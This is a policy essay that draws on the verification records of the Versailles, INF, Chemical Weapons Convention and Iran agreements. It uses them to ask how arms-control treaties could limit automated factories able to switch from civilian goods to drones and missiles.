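The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks and poison gas, and required all arms plants to close except those the Allies had approved. An Allied commission inspected German industry until early 1927. German firms moved some of the forbidden work abroad. Krupp's engineers developed guns with the Swedish firm Bofors, a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines, and the army tested tanks in the Soviet Union. Germany developed its first mass-produced tank under the cover name "agricultural tractor".

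Hitler openly renounced the limits in March 1935. Rebuilding still took years, and most of the tanks that invaded Poland in 1939 were the two lightest types. The limits on factories probably lengthened Germany's rearmament latency, but Britain and France did not use the time to stop Germany from rearming. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* concludes that responding effectively to violations is probably the weakest part of verification systems.

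The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a more precise method. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made one of these, the SS-20, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two looked alike from outside but carried different warheads. American inspectors therefore lived next to the plant for up to 13 years and checked every vehicle leaving it that was large enough to carry an SS-20, a practice called portal monitoring. They also X-rayed missiles in their canisters. Soviet officials refused to allow the X-rays for ten days in March 1990, until the Americans changed their procedures.

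By Hafemeister's account, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the six violations that the American government listed were mostly sloppiness and not militarily significant. The worst problem, which was unrelated to Votkinsk, emerged in 1990, when the United States learned that three Eastern European countries still had 72 Soviet missiles of a banned type, about 4 percent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed. It learned this only because East Germany announced that it was scrapping its share. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after Russia violated it (Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, 2024). The inspectors had left Votkinsk 18 years earlier, and the missile in dispute came from another manufacturer, which portal monitoring at Votkinsk could not have covered.

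The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further and required members to eliminate their production plants. Members declared 97 plants, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They destroyed most of them and converted the rest to civilian work. A converted plant had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant of its kind. Inspectors could check this because making nerve agents requires unusual equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reactors and heavy ventilation.

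Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared plants, but international investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017. They also found that its forces had dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that would remain available under any ban on weapons plants.

The UN General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, but negotiations in Geneva have never properly begun. The conference there works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked talks because a cutoff would leave India with the larger stock. A limit on production favors whoever produced most before it began. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, which have the largest stocks, have found it easy to stop producing.

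The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the only one of these agreements that set capacity to achieve a chosen breakout time. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and kept no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched material. Each centrifuge does a little under one separative work unit (SWU) a year, so the 5,060 could do about 4,500. By the earlier figures, enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 6,200 SWU, or roughly 16 months at that rate. Starting with the permitted stock, which was already partly enriched, brought the time closer to the one year that American officials wanted. They had estimated the breakout time before the deal at two to three months.

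Inspectors monitored both Iran's centrifuges and the workshops that made their parts. Surplus machines went into storage under the inspectors' supervision, so removing one would have been a clear signal. The limits held until 2019, the year after the United States left the deal. Some were due to expire after 10 or 15 years anyway.

### Why a general-purpose factory is harder

Inspectors could watch Votkinsk, a nerve-agent plant or a centrifuge hall because each contained something that civilian industry rarely needs. An automated factory that could switch from tractors to drones with a software change might contain nothing like that. It might make real tractors until the switch, so it might not need the kind of cover name that German engineers used to pass off a tank as a tractor.

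RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army* similarly argues that commercial and military robots increasingly differ only in software and payload. Combat robots do still need hardening and secure communications.

Converted chemical plants must be no easier to turn into weapons factories than other civilian plants. This rule does not prevent quick rearmament if automation lets all civilian plants start making weapons within days.

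According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arms control is most likely to succeed when a technology is easy to tell apart from civilian equipment and has little role in civilian life. General-purpose factories meet neither condition. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error. This argument applies at least as well to robot factories.

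A strict cap on production capacity would extend far into the civilian economy, because it would have to count every civilian plant that could switch to making missiles. To hold the breakout ratio at 10 percent with a limit of 1,000 missiles and a delay of 13 weeks, a country could have capacity for only about 33 missiles a month. Competition would work against such a cap, as Binder argues it would against any ban on robots, and the United States and China would also have to keep the technology from everyone else.

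### Watching the inputs

One proposal is to track something that weapons need instead of limiting factories. The World Economic Forum (2022) suggested that makers of civilian drones should check their customers, citing controls on uranium and industrial chemicals as precedents. Such checks might keep large numbers of drones from terrorists, but they do little to stop a government from ordering its own factories to switch to making weapons.

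Limits on explosives would probably be hard to enforce against small drones, even though civilian machines such as tractors contain no explosives. A million drones carrying a kilogram each would need only 1,000 tons, less than a tenth of a percent of the well over a million tons that American mines and quarries use each year. Mining explosives are cruder than military ones, but a country could also stockpile military explosives in advance. Large missiles are easier to monitor because their solid rocket motors come from a few specialized plants. A treaty could plausibly station monitors at the gates of those plants, as at Votkinsk.

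Limits on chips have the advantage that few companies can make advanced ones. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that recommends slowing AI development, the United States and China agree to a monitored pause. According to Gan, inspectors under the plan would count chips and audit data centers. These checks would cover the chips that train large AI models, but attack drones can fly with small commercial modules, so a country could comply fully and still have all the chips its drones needed. Tracking those modules too would mean tracking a large share of the world's electronics.

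The plan also proposes a cap on robots, which every automated factory uses. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the terms. AI-run industry would have to stay inside special economic zones monitored like data centers, and countries would limit the growth of robot and computer production to fourfold a year. One purpose is to slow the rebuilding of chip plants if the deal collapses.

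A cap of fourfold growth a year is loose for arms control. If convertible output grew that fast, a 13-week delay would have to shrink to about three weeks after one year and six days after two. Binder estimates that a mature automated economy would double every year, which is well within the cap. The cap would mainly restrict growth in the early years, when robot production starts from almost nothing. The reviewer expects it to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, partly because countries would dispute what counts as a robot. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, START I needed 124 definitions, and it covered a much smaller range of objects.

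### Watching inside the factories

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspecting military plants for powerful new weapons and estimates that this would be feasible within two to four years. It also proposes using private financial data and occasional visits to monitor the production and distribution of robots and their parts, as an early warning of automation. According to the paper, lack of political will and the loss of privacy would probably be large obstacles. Inspectors would also struggle to look for weapons that nobody has described yet.

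Civilian factories would need a different approach because there are so many. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at a plant, and at that rate 10,000 factories would need 300,000. Random visits could work better against a large build-up. If inspectors check 5 percent of the plants each week and recognize any weapon they see, a violator using one plant has a 5 percent chance of being caught in the first week, and a violator using 50 plants has a 92 percent chance. Spreading production protects it from bombing but makes it easier for inspectors to find. A violator would do best to put all production in one very large plant, but satellites could see that plant and inspectors could visit it more often.

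Those odds hold only if inspectors can go anywhere, which brings back the problem of exposure that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier treaties. Machines that report their own use might reveal less than inspections do. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, describes computer hardware that uses cryptography to attest how it has been used without disclosing secret details. A machine tool could in principle report only that it had made no part on a banned list. Someone would still have to confirm that the machine had not been altered, that there were no unreported machines, and that the list covered any new designs.

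The article treats mutual warning as a weaker agreement than a cap, but one that rivals might accept while continuing to compete. Warning would shorten the delay, which lowers the breakout ratio as much as cutting output by the same proportion, though warning alone would not prevent cheating.

Factory software could also be designed to refuse orders for banned weapons. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where these would breach a particular treaty. If factories depend on such agents, an order to build banned missiles would fail. But the government that gives the order also owns the factory, so it could install other software unless its rival had a way to check what was running. That raises the inspection problem again. The idea seems most useful against a faction or a hasty official, since replacing the software would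 take time and involve many people.

### Matching capacity and agreeing to wait

If nobody can hide or remove the capacity, rivals could try to keep it equal. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 would have done this with nuclear plants. With equal capacity, the victim can match a build-up, but the cheat still gets its 3,000 extra missiles during the delay.

Equal limits are also hard to define. A cap based on present output would preserve China's large lead in industrial robots, while one based on population would give China about four times the American allowance. *Plan A by AI 2040* finds no natural compromise between the two. Japan abandoned its naval ratio once its leaders would no longer accept a smaller fleet, and Pakistan objects to the fissile material cutoff for a similar reason.

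Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification cannot settle such questions because they are about relative power. The US would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, and China would see one that preserved an American lead as containment. He also asks who would inspect sites linked to the military.

An agreed waiting period would make leaving a treaty safer. If a state had to give 13 weeks' notice before making any banned weapon, its rival could use that time to get its own factories ready. Both could then start on the same day, so an open departure would give neither a lead. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys existing agreements and asks under what conditions limits should relax, which many proposals leave open. Gan's model suggests writing the exit into the deal by setting a fixed date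 to restart development, before monitoring becomes too slow.

A promise to wait works only if the government keeps it. The Soviet Union gave less than two days' warning in 1961, and a frightened government might not wait even if it had meant to. Physical delays are more dependable. Iran's stored centrifuges took time to reinstall, and a treaty could create a similar delay by putting fuzes, warhead molds or rocket-motor tooling under joint seal. Automated workshops would shorten that delay too, because they could make new tooling. Under the AI Futures Project's harsher safeguard, robots would destroy themselves, or the other side would bomb them, if the deal broke down. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that this would be reliable. The safeguard could also make a crisis worse, since each side would have a reason to disable the mechanism or use its robots first.

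Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that states could verifiably promise not to prepare the facilities for a mass build-up if they let treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. He thought they should set this up while relations were calm, because even a threat of force might lead states to abandon a weak agreement. But public anxiety about war, the main political support for arms control, is lowest in calm periods.

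Governments could also limit what armies do instead of what factories make. In the volume with Arbatova, George Perkovich argues that arms control will have to focus more on states' behavior, and on the targets and effects of their operations, than on hardware or software. For example, governments could use satellites to check a ban on massing drones within 100 kilometers of a border, even if nobody knew how many drones a country could build. Such a ban would not limit missiles that can reach their targets from anywhere in the country.
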